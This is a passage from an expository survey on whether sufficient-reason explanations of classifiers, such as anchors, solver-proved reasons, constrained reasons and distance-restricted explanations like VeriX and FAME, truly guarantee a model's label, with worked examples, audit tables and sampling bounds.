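Someone who relies on {a} can reply that the all-ones input will never turn up. If she makes 1,000 decisions a year with a = 1 and the t's are fair coin flips, the chance of even one failure in ten years is about 1%, which is acceptable for most purposes. Her reply is reasonable when nobody gains from causing a failure, the process that produces the inputs is stable, and the number of uses is far below 1/ε. Günther and colleagues likewise accept that unreliable explanations may do little harm in exploring data or debugging code, but not where people expect to rely on them.

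The reply is weaker for language models because they are used so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Behaviour that never appears in the evaluation can appear in use, even if the kind of query stays the same. Parulekar and Liu study events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, which would happen about once a day at a billion queries a day.

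The reply is even weaker for inputs that the old data never contained, because their absence may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet. A broken sensor or a data-entry error can produce such an input. An engineer who makes this reply needs a reason to think that these inputs can't reach the model, such as a check that rejects them first.

For some claims, it doesn't matter whether a real input ever falls in the region. If the twenty t's are protected features, the all-ones input makes the decision biased even if no applicant ever has that combination.

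## Can testing establish the guarantee?

Most people who want an explanation can't write the model as a formula and give it to a solver. Often they can only submit inputs and read the labels, as when a company runs the model on its own servers. They can still test a proposed reason by fixing its features, filling in the others at random and checking whether the label changes. A single change disproves the claim that the reason guarantees the label for every input with those features. If the label never changes, what the tester can conclude depends on how many inputs they tried and how they chose them.

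### How the anchor algorithm works

The best-known method of this kind finds anchors, the if-then rules that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It requires access to the model's predictions and a distribution D to draw test inputs from. For tables, it keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a dataset. For text, it replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech. For images, it pastes another picture over everything outside the chosen patches.

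The simplest version of the search goes like this:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Form candidate rules by adding one condition that the explained input satisfies.
3. Draw inputs that match each candidate, run the model on them, and pick the candidate that keeps the label most often.
4. If that candidate's precision is above the target with enough confidence, return it as an anchor. Otherwise go back to step 2 and add another condition.

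The algorithm decides how many inputs to draw by keeping a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In each round it draws one more input for the candidate with the highest estimate and one for the rival with the highest upper limit, so clearly bad candidates get few draws. These rounds stop when the rival's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. If the leader's interval still contains the target of 0.95, the algorithm keeps sampling until the whole interval is above or below the target. Ribeiro and colleagues set the confidence level to 95%.

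The version they used in their experiments keeps ten candidates at a time instead of one and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every value of the explained input has a precision of 1.

In the 21-feature example with fair coins, the empty rule has a precision of about 0.5. Adding the condition that one of the t's is 0 gives 0.5, while adding a = 1 instead gives 0.999999, so the search picks {a} in its first round. A simple 95% lower limit rises above 0.95 after 59 draws without a failure, and the chance that those draws include the one counterexample is about 1 in 18,000. The algorithm returns {a}, which is correct for the problem it was designed to solve.

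Anchors also do well on that question with real data. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain three kinds of model on three datasets, then applied the anchors to held-out records. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a matching input drawn from D loses its label with probability p. The chance that n independent draws all keep it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n, this is about e^−3, or 5%. After n draws without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

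| Draws without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3.1 million | 0.0001% |

The limit shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. For {a}, 10,000 uniform draws miss the counterexample 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3.1 million draws. Only 1,048,576 inputs match {a}, so running the model once on each takes a third as many runs and is certain to find the counterexample. The bank's explanation leaves 37 yes-or-no facts open, so checking every matching input takes 137 billion runs, while random sampling would need about 410 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding a single counterexample.

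Someone who knows only the model's answers must test every matching input to rule out every counterexample, however cleverly she chooses her tests. If she leaves even one untested, some other classifier gives the same answers to all her tests but a different label on that input, and she can't tell which of the two she has. She can avoid testing every matching input only if she knows something about how the model works inside. For example, if she knows the model is monotonic, she needs only two runs.

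The 3/n limit also assumes that she chose the rule before drawing the test inputs. Suppose she tries 1,000 rules, each with a true precision of 0.95, and makes 100 draws for each. About six of the rules will show no failures. If she reports one of those, 3/n gives a limit of 3%, although the true failure rate is 5%. Allowing for 1,000 candidates raises the limit from 3/n to about 10/n.

She could object that these limits ignore her prior beliefs. Suppose she thinks {a} is equally likely to have no counterexample or exactly one. Then 10,000 uniform draws without a failure raise her probability that there is none from 50% to 50.2%, and raising it to 95% takes 3.1 million. Prior beliefs can give "none" a positive probability, which the 3/n limit can't, but the tests raise that probability very little until the number of tests approaches the number of matching inputs.

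### The 2019 solver audit

In 2019 Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to look for counterexamples to each anchor for their boosted trees, which had 50 trees per class. They explained every distinct record in five datasets: Adult, Lending Club loans, reoffending by released prisoners, COMPAS, and German credit. The table also gives the average number of features in the anchors and in minimal sufficient reasons for the same predictions.

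| Dataset | Records | Anchors with a counterexample | Features per anchor | Features per minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last two columns largely explain the third. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the label for every input that shares their values, and a search for short rules tends to find them. On German credit, a minimal reason needs nine features on average, but the anchor algorithm stops at about two because two already reach the target precision. The solver took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per anchor on average, so the check is fast for models of this size.

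One such anchor, for the pit viper in the Zoo dataset, predicts "reptile" for any animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian because it has no tail and isn't venomous. Here, checking the rule against the dataset would have refuted it.

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) argues from the audit that anchors mislead the people who rely on them and should not be used in high-risk domains. He mentions the objection that the audit treats every combination of values as possible, and notes that a later audit with some knowledge of the domain gave less negative results on average.

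A second objection applies even if every combination is possible. The audit records only whether an anchor has a counterexample, not how many it has. It would count {a}, which is wrong about one input in a million, as a failure just like a rule that is wrong about half of them. The 80.5% for Adult is a share of anchors, not the share of inputs that the anchors get wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues promised only that the prediction would almost always stay the same. The audit refutes the stronger claim that the other features don't matter at all. Readers could also take that claim from their paper, which describes anchors in nearly those words.

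The pit viper's anchor fixes two of the model's seven yes-or-no features, milk and fins, so we can check all 32 combinations of the other five by hand. The model predicts "reptile" for three of them, so the anchor's precision is about 9% if all combinations are equally likely. But most of those combinations describe animals that don't exist, such as feathered ones with six legs.

### Counting failures instead of finding one

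Also in 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this kind of count for real models in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because these translate exactly into Boolean formulas. With a model counter, a program that computes how many inputs satisfy a formula, they counted the inputs that match an anchor and those that also keep the label. The anchor's precision is the second count divided by the first.

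They explained 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets. The anchor algorithm reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.34 for Adult and 0.25 for recidivism. When they counted only matching inputs that differ from the explained one in at most half of the free features, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.20 and 0.21.

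The two figures probably differ because they use different distributions. The anchor algorithm copies the free values from rows of real data, while the count gives every combination the same weight. Unlucky sampling can't explain gaps this large. If an anchor's precision were 0.65 under the distribution that the algorithm samples from, the chance of 59 draws without a failure would be about one in 100 billion. Izza and colleagues later found that anchors fitted to uniform samples usually scored much better under a uniform count, which also supports this explanation. So Narodytska and colleagues showed that the reported 0.99 doesn't hold across the whole input space, but not that it was wrong for the data.

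Their counts are also approximate. With the settings they used, the counter guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, with a probability of at least 80%. A ratio of two such counts could come out as 0.99 when the true ratio is 0.65. They reasonably rely on earlier tests, in which the typical error was about 4%, and their own preliminary experiments gave similar results. The accuracy of their figures is therefore supported more by these tests than by the counter's proven error bound.

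### Anchors that contradict each other

An input that satisfies two anchors with different predictions must be a counterexample to one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, because anchors have high precision and the procedure for choosing which anchors to show a user favours sets with little overlap.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for conflicts between anchors by repeating the original experiments on three datasets with four kinds of model each. They generated anchors for all the validation inputs, then used a solver to check whether any input could satisfy both rules in each pair with different predictions. The solver needed only the text of the rules and simple facts about values, such as that a length of 17 is not above 30. This is a rare way to refute, without a formula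 for the model or even access to it, the claim that the rules guarantee the prediction on every input.

All twelve combinations of dataset and model had conflicts. The share of anchor pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for random forests on the recidivism data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the lending data. Boosted trees on the Adult data produced 565 anchors and 3,195 conflicting pairs. These percentages don't show how many anchors have counterexamples, because one overly broad anchor can conflict with many others.

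Conflicts are compatible with high precision. Suppose two conflicting anchors have coverages c1 and c2 and a precision of at least 0.95 each. Every input that satisfies both is an error for at least one of them, so

Pr(an input satisfies both) ≤ 0.05 × (c1 + c2).

If two conflicting anchors each cover 10% of inputs, at most 1% of inputs can satisfy both, so Ribeiro and colleagues were right that a user would seldom see a given pair conflict. But a bank that issues thousands of anchors as reasons for its decisions would probably issue some that contradict each other, and an applicant could point this out.

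In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) state axioms that an explainer should satisfy. They study explainers that generate explanations from a finite dataset, as an abstraction of Anchors and LIME. These explainers break some of the axioms, including one that prevents incorrect explanations. Explainers that use the whole feature space can satisfy that axiom.

### What an exact precision costs

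If sampling leaves doubt, one could try to compute the precision exactly. This is usually harder than proving that the reason guarantees the prediction on every input, because it requires counting the counterexamples.

Wäldchen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether an input has a small explanation, meaning a set of at most k features with a precision of at least δ. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. The NP part comes from choosing among a huge number of sets, and the PP part comes from the counting needed to check each one. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm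 does much better than giving the whole input as the explanation.

Part of this difficulty disappears if near misses don't matter. Suppose we only need to tell sets with precision of at least δ from sets with precision below δ − γ. Then we can draw 2 ln 3/γ² inputs, rounded up, and accept the set if the share that keeps the label is at least δ − γ/2. This gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and repeating it can make errors as rare as we like. A gap γ of 0.05 takes 879 draws, and a gap of 0.01 takes 21,973. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of features, which makes sampling attractive for checking a single set. Choosing among sets is still as hard to approximate as before.

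Counting is easy in a decision tree, because one only has to add up the shares of matching inputs that reach leaves with the right label. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is still intractable for every fixed δ, unless P = NP. However, both smallest and minimal reasons can be found in polynomial time if every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, and minimal ones can also be found in polynomial time if the tree is monotonic. The paper also encodes the general problem for a solver, which could handle practical cases.

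#### An efficient method for linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method for linear models with binary features and uniform sampling. It scores each feature by how much it helps the prediction. In their example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the output is 1 when the weighted sum is at least 5. The explained input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The first feature scores 5, because changing it would lower the sum by 5. The third scores 3, because its weight is −3 and its value is 0, so changing it would lower the sum by 3. The fourth scores 2. The other two each score −1, because changing either would raise the sum by 1.

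They prove that taking the features in order of score always gives the highest precision for a set of that size:

| Fixed features | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1 |

This removes the choice among sets and leaves only the choice of how far down the list to go, which a binary search settles in a few steps. Computing the precision exactly at each step is still #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Sampling gives a good estimate, but that doesn't help if the true precision is almost equal to δ.

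They avoid such cases by picking a random threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε and looking for a smallest explanation for that threshold. A random threshold is unlikely to fall very close to any of the few precisions that the search examines. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, in 1/ε and in one over the allowed chance of failure, but the constants are large. Subercaseaux and colleagues call the method computationally demanding for 500 features, an ε of 0.1 and a failure chance of 1%. For these values, their formula gives well over 100 million draws at each step.

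A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the size of the explanation, as in the earlier example with 1 and 251 features. For linear models, proving the claim for every input is easier than computing the exact precision.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling can measure rare failures that plain sampling would miss. It draws inputs from a different distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose we test {a} with t's that are each 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The all-ones input then has probability 0.12, so it appears about 1,200 times in 10,000 draws. Each appearance counts as (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.000008, of a failure. Adding these up and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate close to the true rate of one in 1,048,576, with a standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would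 need over a billion draws for the same accuracy.

Importance sampling works here only because we guessed correctly which way to bias the t's. If we had made each t equal 1 with probability 0.1, the counterexample would come up once in 10^20 draws, and the estimated failure rate would almost certainly be 0. So an estimate of 0 from importance sampling doesn't prove the guarantee either, and it can be weaker evidence than an estimate of 0 from plain sampling.

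In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two approaches on small transformers with precisely defined input distributions. The first was importance sampling, guided by a search for inputs that produce the rare output. The second was to fit a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolate it to the rare output. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling. Jones and colleagues also extrapolate in their forecasts for deployed models. They measure how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, and use the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

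Extrapolation assumes that rare failures are extreme cases of something that varies gradually among common inputs. This is plausible for a behaviour that many queries make slightly more likely. It doesn't hold for a fraud filter with one stored transaction, or for a planted trigger, because testing ordinary inputs reveals neither.

### Testing with an adversary

One can train an opponent to find the failures instead of drawing tests at random. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) does this with three programs named after a type of proof system in computer science. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of each input and can decline to answer. Merlin picks a part meant to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana picks a part meant to lead it to the wrong one.

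Two error rates on test data then describe how well this works. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the correct class from Arthur. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which Morgana gets the wrong class from him. If two classes are equally common and Morgana succeeds whenever success is possible, the average precision of the parts that Merlin picks is at least

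1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s).

Precision here is the probability that another input with the same part has the same true class. If both errors are 1% and κ is 1, the average precision is at least 0.98.

The number κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, and an example shows why the bound must include it. Suppose there are 100 small marks, all equally common in cat pictures, and every cat picture has exactly one. Among dog pictures, 1% have all 100 marks and the rest have none. Merlin can point to the mark in any cat picture, and Arthur answers "cat" whenever he sees a mark, so ε_c is 0. Morgana can fool Arthur only with the 1% of dog pictures that have marks, so ε_s is 0.01. Both errors are small, but any single mark appears in 1% of cat pictures and 1% of dog pictures, so its precision is only 1/2. In this example κ is 100, and the bound gives exactly 1/2.

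This approach has the advantage of bounding precision without a model of the data distribution. But it requires estimating or bounding κ for the dataset, and it depends on Morgana's skill, because a weak Morgana makes Arthur look more reliable than he is. The result is also only an average precision under the data distribution, estimated from a finite test set, so the 3/n limit applies even when the measured error is zero.

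An opponent can find a counterexample quickly if a score gets gradually worse as inputs approach it. In the running example, the output is 1 for every input that matches {a}, except when every t is 1. The outputs therefore don't show whether a search is getting closer, and an opponent that sees only outputs has to try about half a million inputs on average.

### Auditing explanations from outside

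All these tests assume that the tester can choose the inputs, but an outside auditor may have only past decisions and the explanations that came with them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what the auditor can learn by pooling them. Each explanation in their setting consists of a region around the explained input and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions in that region. An anchor fits this description because its conditions define a region and its rule assigns the same label to every input in it.

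The auditor can check an explanation only against other decisions in the same region. There are proven lower and upper bounds on how many decisions this takes, and the number depends mainly on the probability of the smallest region, called the locality of the explanations. If that probability is λ, an auditor needs at least roughly 1/λ decisions. With many features, the regions can be so improbable that no realistic number of decisions is enough, and a company could then invent its explanations undetected.

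The coverage of a sufficient reason is the probability that an input falls in its region. A test needs 59 matching inputs before it could show, at 95% confidence, that precision is above 0.95. For an explanation that covers 10% of applicants, finding that many takes about 590 past decisions. The 30-pixel explanations for handwritten digits cover about 1 image in 130,000, so they would need nearly eight million images.

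## Can the guarantee be limited to realistic inputs?

A proof over the whole input space often has to fix extra features just to exclude inputs that nobody will ever submit, such as winged elephants. Testing avoids this but can't rule out rare counterexamples. A third option is to keep the proof and shrink the set of inputs it covers. If R is the set of inputs we care about, the claim becomes

for all z in R with z_S = x_S, f(z) = f(x).

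A solver checks this in the usual way, with "z is in R" added to its formula. Two common choices for R are the combinations of values that can occur (a domain constraint) and the inputs close to the explained one (a distance limit).

### One impossible input

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2. The output is 1 exactly when they are equal. The constraint is "X1 implies X2", which would be true if X1 meant "is pregnant" and X2 meant "is a woman".

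| X1 | X2 | f | f under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | impossible input |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason for the output on (1, 1) is {X1, X2}. Fixing X1 alone allows (1, 0) and fixing X2 alone allows (0, 1), both of which have output 0. The constraint removes (1, 0), so X1 alone becomes a sufficient reason.

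f(1, 0) is still 0, so "whenever X1 = 1, the output is 1" is false if that input ever occurs. The shorter reason {X1} also covers no more possible inputs than {X1, X2}, because (1, 1) is the only possible input that matches either one. The reader now has to know the constraint to see why X2 can be left out.

Limiting the guarantee to inputs that satisfy a constraint never requires a longer reason. If every input that matches a reason keeps the label, so does every matching input that satisfies the constraint, and the reason is still sufficient. It may no longer be minimal, in which case we can delete features, sometimes nearly all of them, until it is. For example, if X1 = 1 implies that X2 to Xn are all 1, a reason that fixes all n features at 1 shrinks to X1 = 1 alone.

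### "Implies" or "and"

Let κ be the constraint and φ the statement that the output is 1. Gorji and Rubin prove that the reasons for output 1 under the constraint are the ordinary reasons for "κ implies φ". This formula is false only for possible inputs with output 0, so only possible inputs can be counterexamples.

Using "κ and φ" instead would make the formula false for every impossible input, so each one would count as a counterexample that the reason has to exclude. Gorji and Rubin show the difference with a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, built from 6,945 records. They split each category, such as age band, into several yes-or-no variables, exactly one of which can be true. For one patient, ignoring this constraint gave a reason with four conditions. Using "κ implies φ" gave a reason with three, and "κ and φ" gave one that fixed every category variable.

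The four-condition reason was still valid and minimal under "implies". It covered more patients because, for age, it only ruled out bands 6 and 7, whereas the three-condition reason required band 1. Gorji and Rubin return both, since a user might prefer either the shorter reason or the more general one.

Constraints can also produce a new kind of reason. Another of their trees predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. For a board with X's across the top row and O's in the two bottom corners, they found 8 reasons without constraints and 46 after requiring that the numbers of X's and O's fit alternating turns. One of the 46 is that three particular squares are empty and O holds the bottom right corner. This reason includes none of the squares X holds, but it is correct for finished games because O would have needed more turns than the rules allow to complete a line, and a finished board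 with empty squares isn't a draw.

### Do these proofs assume a distribution?

A claim about every input involves no probabilities. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) are therefore wrong, taken literally, when they object in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that formal explanations assume features to be independent and uniformly distributed. In the earlier table of 100 bank applicants, permanent jobs and high incomes are strongly correlated and far from uniformly distributed, but all four combinations occur, so a proof about the bank's classifier would be the same if a coin flip decided each feature.

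The proofs assume that any value of one feature can occur with any value of another, which can be true even when the features are correlated. A constraint shortens a reason only by excluding combinations completely, so knowing that a combination is rare doesn't help. Only one of the bank's applicants has a permanent job and a low income, but that one applicant is enough to keep income in the reason for approving someone.

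The rest of the objection, that proofs without constraints can be needlessly long, is sound.

### Learning the rules from data

Nobody can write down every constraint by hand, so Yu and colleagues learn them from the training data:

1. Delete the column of labels.
2. Pick one value of one feature, such as "status is married", and treat it as the thing to predict.
3. Use a solver to list the minimal if-then rules that predict it without a single exception in the training rows.
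4. Repeat for the other values and features, skipping rules that are logically equivalent to earlier ones.

One rule the method found in census records is "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". The method was tested on 62 datasets, made by dividing the numbers in 24 public datasets into intervals in different ways. It found an average of 2,116 rules per dataset and took less than 30 seconds on 59 of the 62. On average, a rule held for about 99% of the rows set aside for testing.

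They then explained predictions with and without the shorter rules. The table shows the average size of the smallest reasons for boosted trees and binarized neural networks.

| Dataset | Trees, no rules | Trees, with rules | Networks, no rules | Networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Lending | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

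For some individual predictions by the networks, the rules shrank the smallest reason from 17 features to 2. But they make explanations of how to change a decision larger. For the boosted trees on Adult, the smallest set of features someone would have to change grew from 1.1 to 2.1 on average. Without the rules, such an explanation might change a man's marital status to unmarried but still list him as a husband.

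#### The audit with rules

Yu and colleagues also did a solver audit like the one Ignatiev and colleagues ran in 2019, but ignored counterexamples that break a learned rule. The table shows the average share of explanations that passed.

| Explainer | Trees, no rules | Trees, with rules | Networks, no rules | Networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% | 61% | 8% | 48% |
| SHAP | 73% | 94% | 59% | 95% |
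| Anchors | 14% | 73% | 7% | 70% |

For LIME and SHAP, the audit treated the features whose scores supported the prediction as the explanation. An explanation that fixes more features passes more easily, and most of those that passed contained features that could be dropped. The high figures for SHAP therefore don't show that it picks out the right features.

The figures for anchors support the complaint that the 2019 audit counted impossible inputs. For boosted trees, about two thirds of the anchors that failed without the learned rules passed with them. But 27% of all the anchors still had a counterexample that obeyed every rule.

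Yu and colleagues consider the new figures closer to reality, provided that the rules are valid. They are probably right, though the method can still discard a realistic counterexample because of a false rule, or keep an unrealistic one because it missed a true constraint.

### When a learned rule fails in use

A rule can hold for all the training data and still be false. Yu and colleagues have a small example, based on six census records, that shows what happens then. The classifier has three steps:

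1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

The model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family". Over the whole input space, the reason must include his marital status, relationship and sex. In the six records, every man who is not in a family is separated. If we accept this as a rule, marital status is redundant, and the reason becomes "male and not in a family". But only one of the six records describes such a man, which is little evidence for the rule.

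Suppose two new men, both recorded as not in a family, break the rule. One has never married, and step 2 still predicts a low income for him. The other is married but lives apart from his wife, and step 1 predicts a high income for him, although he matches the explanation. The proof covered neither man. When an input breaks a rule that the proof used, we have to run the model to find out whether the label changes.

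Yu and colleagues can identify the rules that a reason depends on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the solver can still prove the reason. They keep a rule only if the proof fails without it. In this example that leaves one rule, which most readers would reject at once.

Software can also test each new input against these rules before anyone relies on the explanation. The earlier classifier with two temperature sensors outputs "overheating" when u exceeds 0.5 and the readings differ by less than 0.1. If the readings are constrained to differ by less than 0.1, u = 0.8 is a sufficient reason. When that constraint only describes past records, a broken sensor can still make the readings differ by 0.1 or more, and the classifier then won't output "overheating" even if u = 0.8. But if the controller rejects all such pairs of readings, the guarantee holds for every input that reaches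 the classifier.

Without such a check, the guarantee depends on how often the rules hold. Suppose a reason depends on k rules that each fail on a share r of new inputs. At most a share kr of new inputs break any of these rules, so the failure rate among inputs that match the reason is at most kr divided by the coverage. With three rules that each fail 1% of the time and a coverage of 10%, this limit is 30%. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't conclude that from the rules' 99% accuracy alone.

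### Reasons that come from the constraint

A minimal sufficient reason can contain a feature that the model doesn't use if the guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy a constraint, but never if it covers the whole input space. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that outputs 1 when f1 = 0 and ignores f2. If the constraint is that f1 = 1 implies f2 = 1, then f2 = 0 guarantees that f1 = 0, so f2 = 0 is a minimal sufficient reason for the output on (0, 0).

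A sufficient reason can even be a feature value that counts against the prediction. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1. If a and b are always 1 when c is 0, then c = 0 is a sufficient reason for output 1, even though it lowers the number of 1s.

There can also be many such reasons. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that outputs its last feature, with a constraint that ties this feature to the number of 1s among the others. For example, there might be 21 features, with the last equal to 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. If every feature is 1, any ten of those twenty form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons that leave out the only feature the model uses.

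Limiting the guarantee to realistic inputs undermines a test for bias. Darwiche and Hirth proved that, over the whole input space, a decision is unbiased if it has a sufficient reason without protected features. Suppose a model approves all women and rejects all men, sex is the only protected feature, and only women can be pregnant. Among realistic inputs, pregnancy is then a sufficient reason for approving a pregnant woman. This reason contains no protected feature, yet the model decides by sex alone. Over the whole input space, pregnancy is not a sufficient reason, because the model would reject a pregnant man.

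To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud discard a reason if another reason for the same decision covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. In their two-feature example, f1 = 0 covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while f2 = 0 covers only (0, 0), so they discard f2 = 0. The same test removes all 184,756 reasons above, and it removes pregnancy as a reason because being a woman covers more people. A stricter version also requires the reason to be minimal, and the strictest keeps only one of any group of reasons that cover the same possible inputs.

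These explanations are harder to check than ordinary ones. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking them is Π2P-complete. Π2P contains problems of the form "for every x, is there some y?", and most computer scientists believe its complete problems are harder than those in coNP. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define versions of these explanations that consider only the rows of a dataset. Checking that a reason is sufficient then takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, even without access to the model's internals.

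Explanations computed only from a dataset treat its inputs as the only possible ones, so they can fail on any others. In one example, the output is 1 when f1 and f2 are both 1 or when f3 and f4 are both 1. In a sample of six rows, f2 is 1 whenever f1 is, so f1 = 1 is a sufficient reason for output 1 within the sample. But the output is 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0), which is not in the sample.

Explanations for different inputs can also contradict each other. A model might classify a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

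### Staying close to the explained input

The other way to limit the guarantee is by distance. A distance-restricted explanation with radius ε is a set S such that

for all z with z_S = x_S and d(z, x) ≤ ε, f(z) = f(x).

For images, the distance d is usually the largest change in any pixel, so each free pixel can become brighter or darker by at most ε.

If S is empty, this is the definition of local robustness, so a model that is robust at x needs no fixed features there. Otherwise, the explanation lists features that must stay fixed for the label to be robust. Programs that verify robustness can check such explanations directly, because fixing some features only shrinks the set of inputs. Any counterexample they find is an adversarial input that matches x on the features in S.

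The explanation depends on the radius. Suppose the two temperature sensors both read 0.8. The classifier stops outputting "overheating" once the readings differ by 0.1 or more.

| Radius | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | the empty set |
| from 0.05 to just below 0.1 | {u} and {v} |
| 0.1 or more | {u, v} |

Two readings can end up 2ε apart if both can move by ε, but only ε apart if one is fixed. An explanation that holds at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, but it may fail at a larger one. An explanation that holds when the radius is as large as the whole range of the features is an ordinary sufficient reason.

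### From VeriX to FAME

*VeriX* (2022) introduced a method for computing distance-restricted explanations of neural networks. The method ranks the features by how sensitive the output is to each, then uses a solver to test them one at a time. Its test cases were image classifiers and a system that steers an aircraft on a taxiway.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX that tests pixels in batches. If half of the remaining pixels can vary together without changing the label, a single check is enough to leave them all out of the explanation. If not, the program splits that half and tries again. VeriX+ also tests the pixels in a better order. These changes cut the time by up to 90% on MNIST digits and the size of the explanations by up to 38% on GTSRB, a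 set of photographs of traffic signs. An unusually large explanation also proved to be a useful sign that the prediction is wrong or that the input is unlike the training data.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the exact solving with quicker calculations of upper and lower bounds, which also make it possible to free many features at once. Those features must be tested together, because two features can each be safe to free alone but not together. In the 21-feature example, if a, t19 and t20 are fixed, we can free t19 or t20 but not both.

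Their method therefore adds up the most that each feature could do to help each competing class. In one of their small examples, the predicted class has a safe margin of 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2, and three features can reduce these margins by at most the following amounts:

| Feature | Margin over class 1 | Margin over class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Features 1 and 3 together can reduce the first margin by at most 5 and the second by at most 11, so both can vary freely. Letting feature 2 vary too could reduce a margin of 10 by 12, so feature 2 stays fixed. The bounds are loose when many features vary at once. To tighten them, the method assumes that at most a certain number of features change, frees no more than that number, and then recalculates.

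Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on a laptop. Each size is the average number of fixed features, excluding images for which the model was already robust.

| Network | Radius | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time | FAME size | FAME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
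| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its explanations were smaller on three. Because FAME's bounds are loose, its explanations can contain features that an exact solver would remove. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on FAME's results for the convolutional MNIST network, the average explanation size fell from 122 to 114, but the time rose to 34 seconds.

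These networks are still small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The one for MNIST has 8,070 weights and biases, only slightly more than the network for which Gomes and colleagues proved reasons sufficient over the whole input space.

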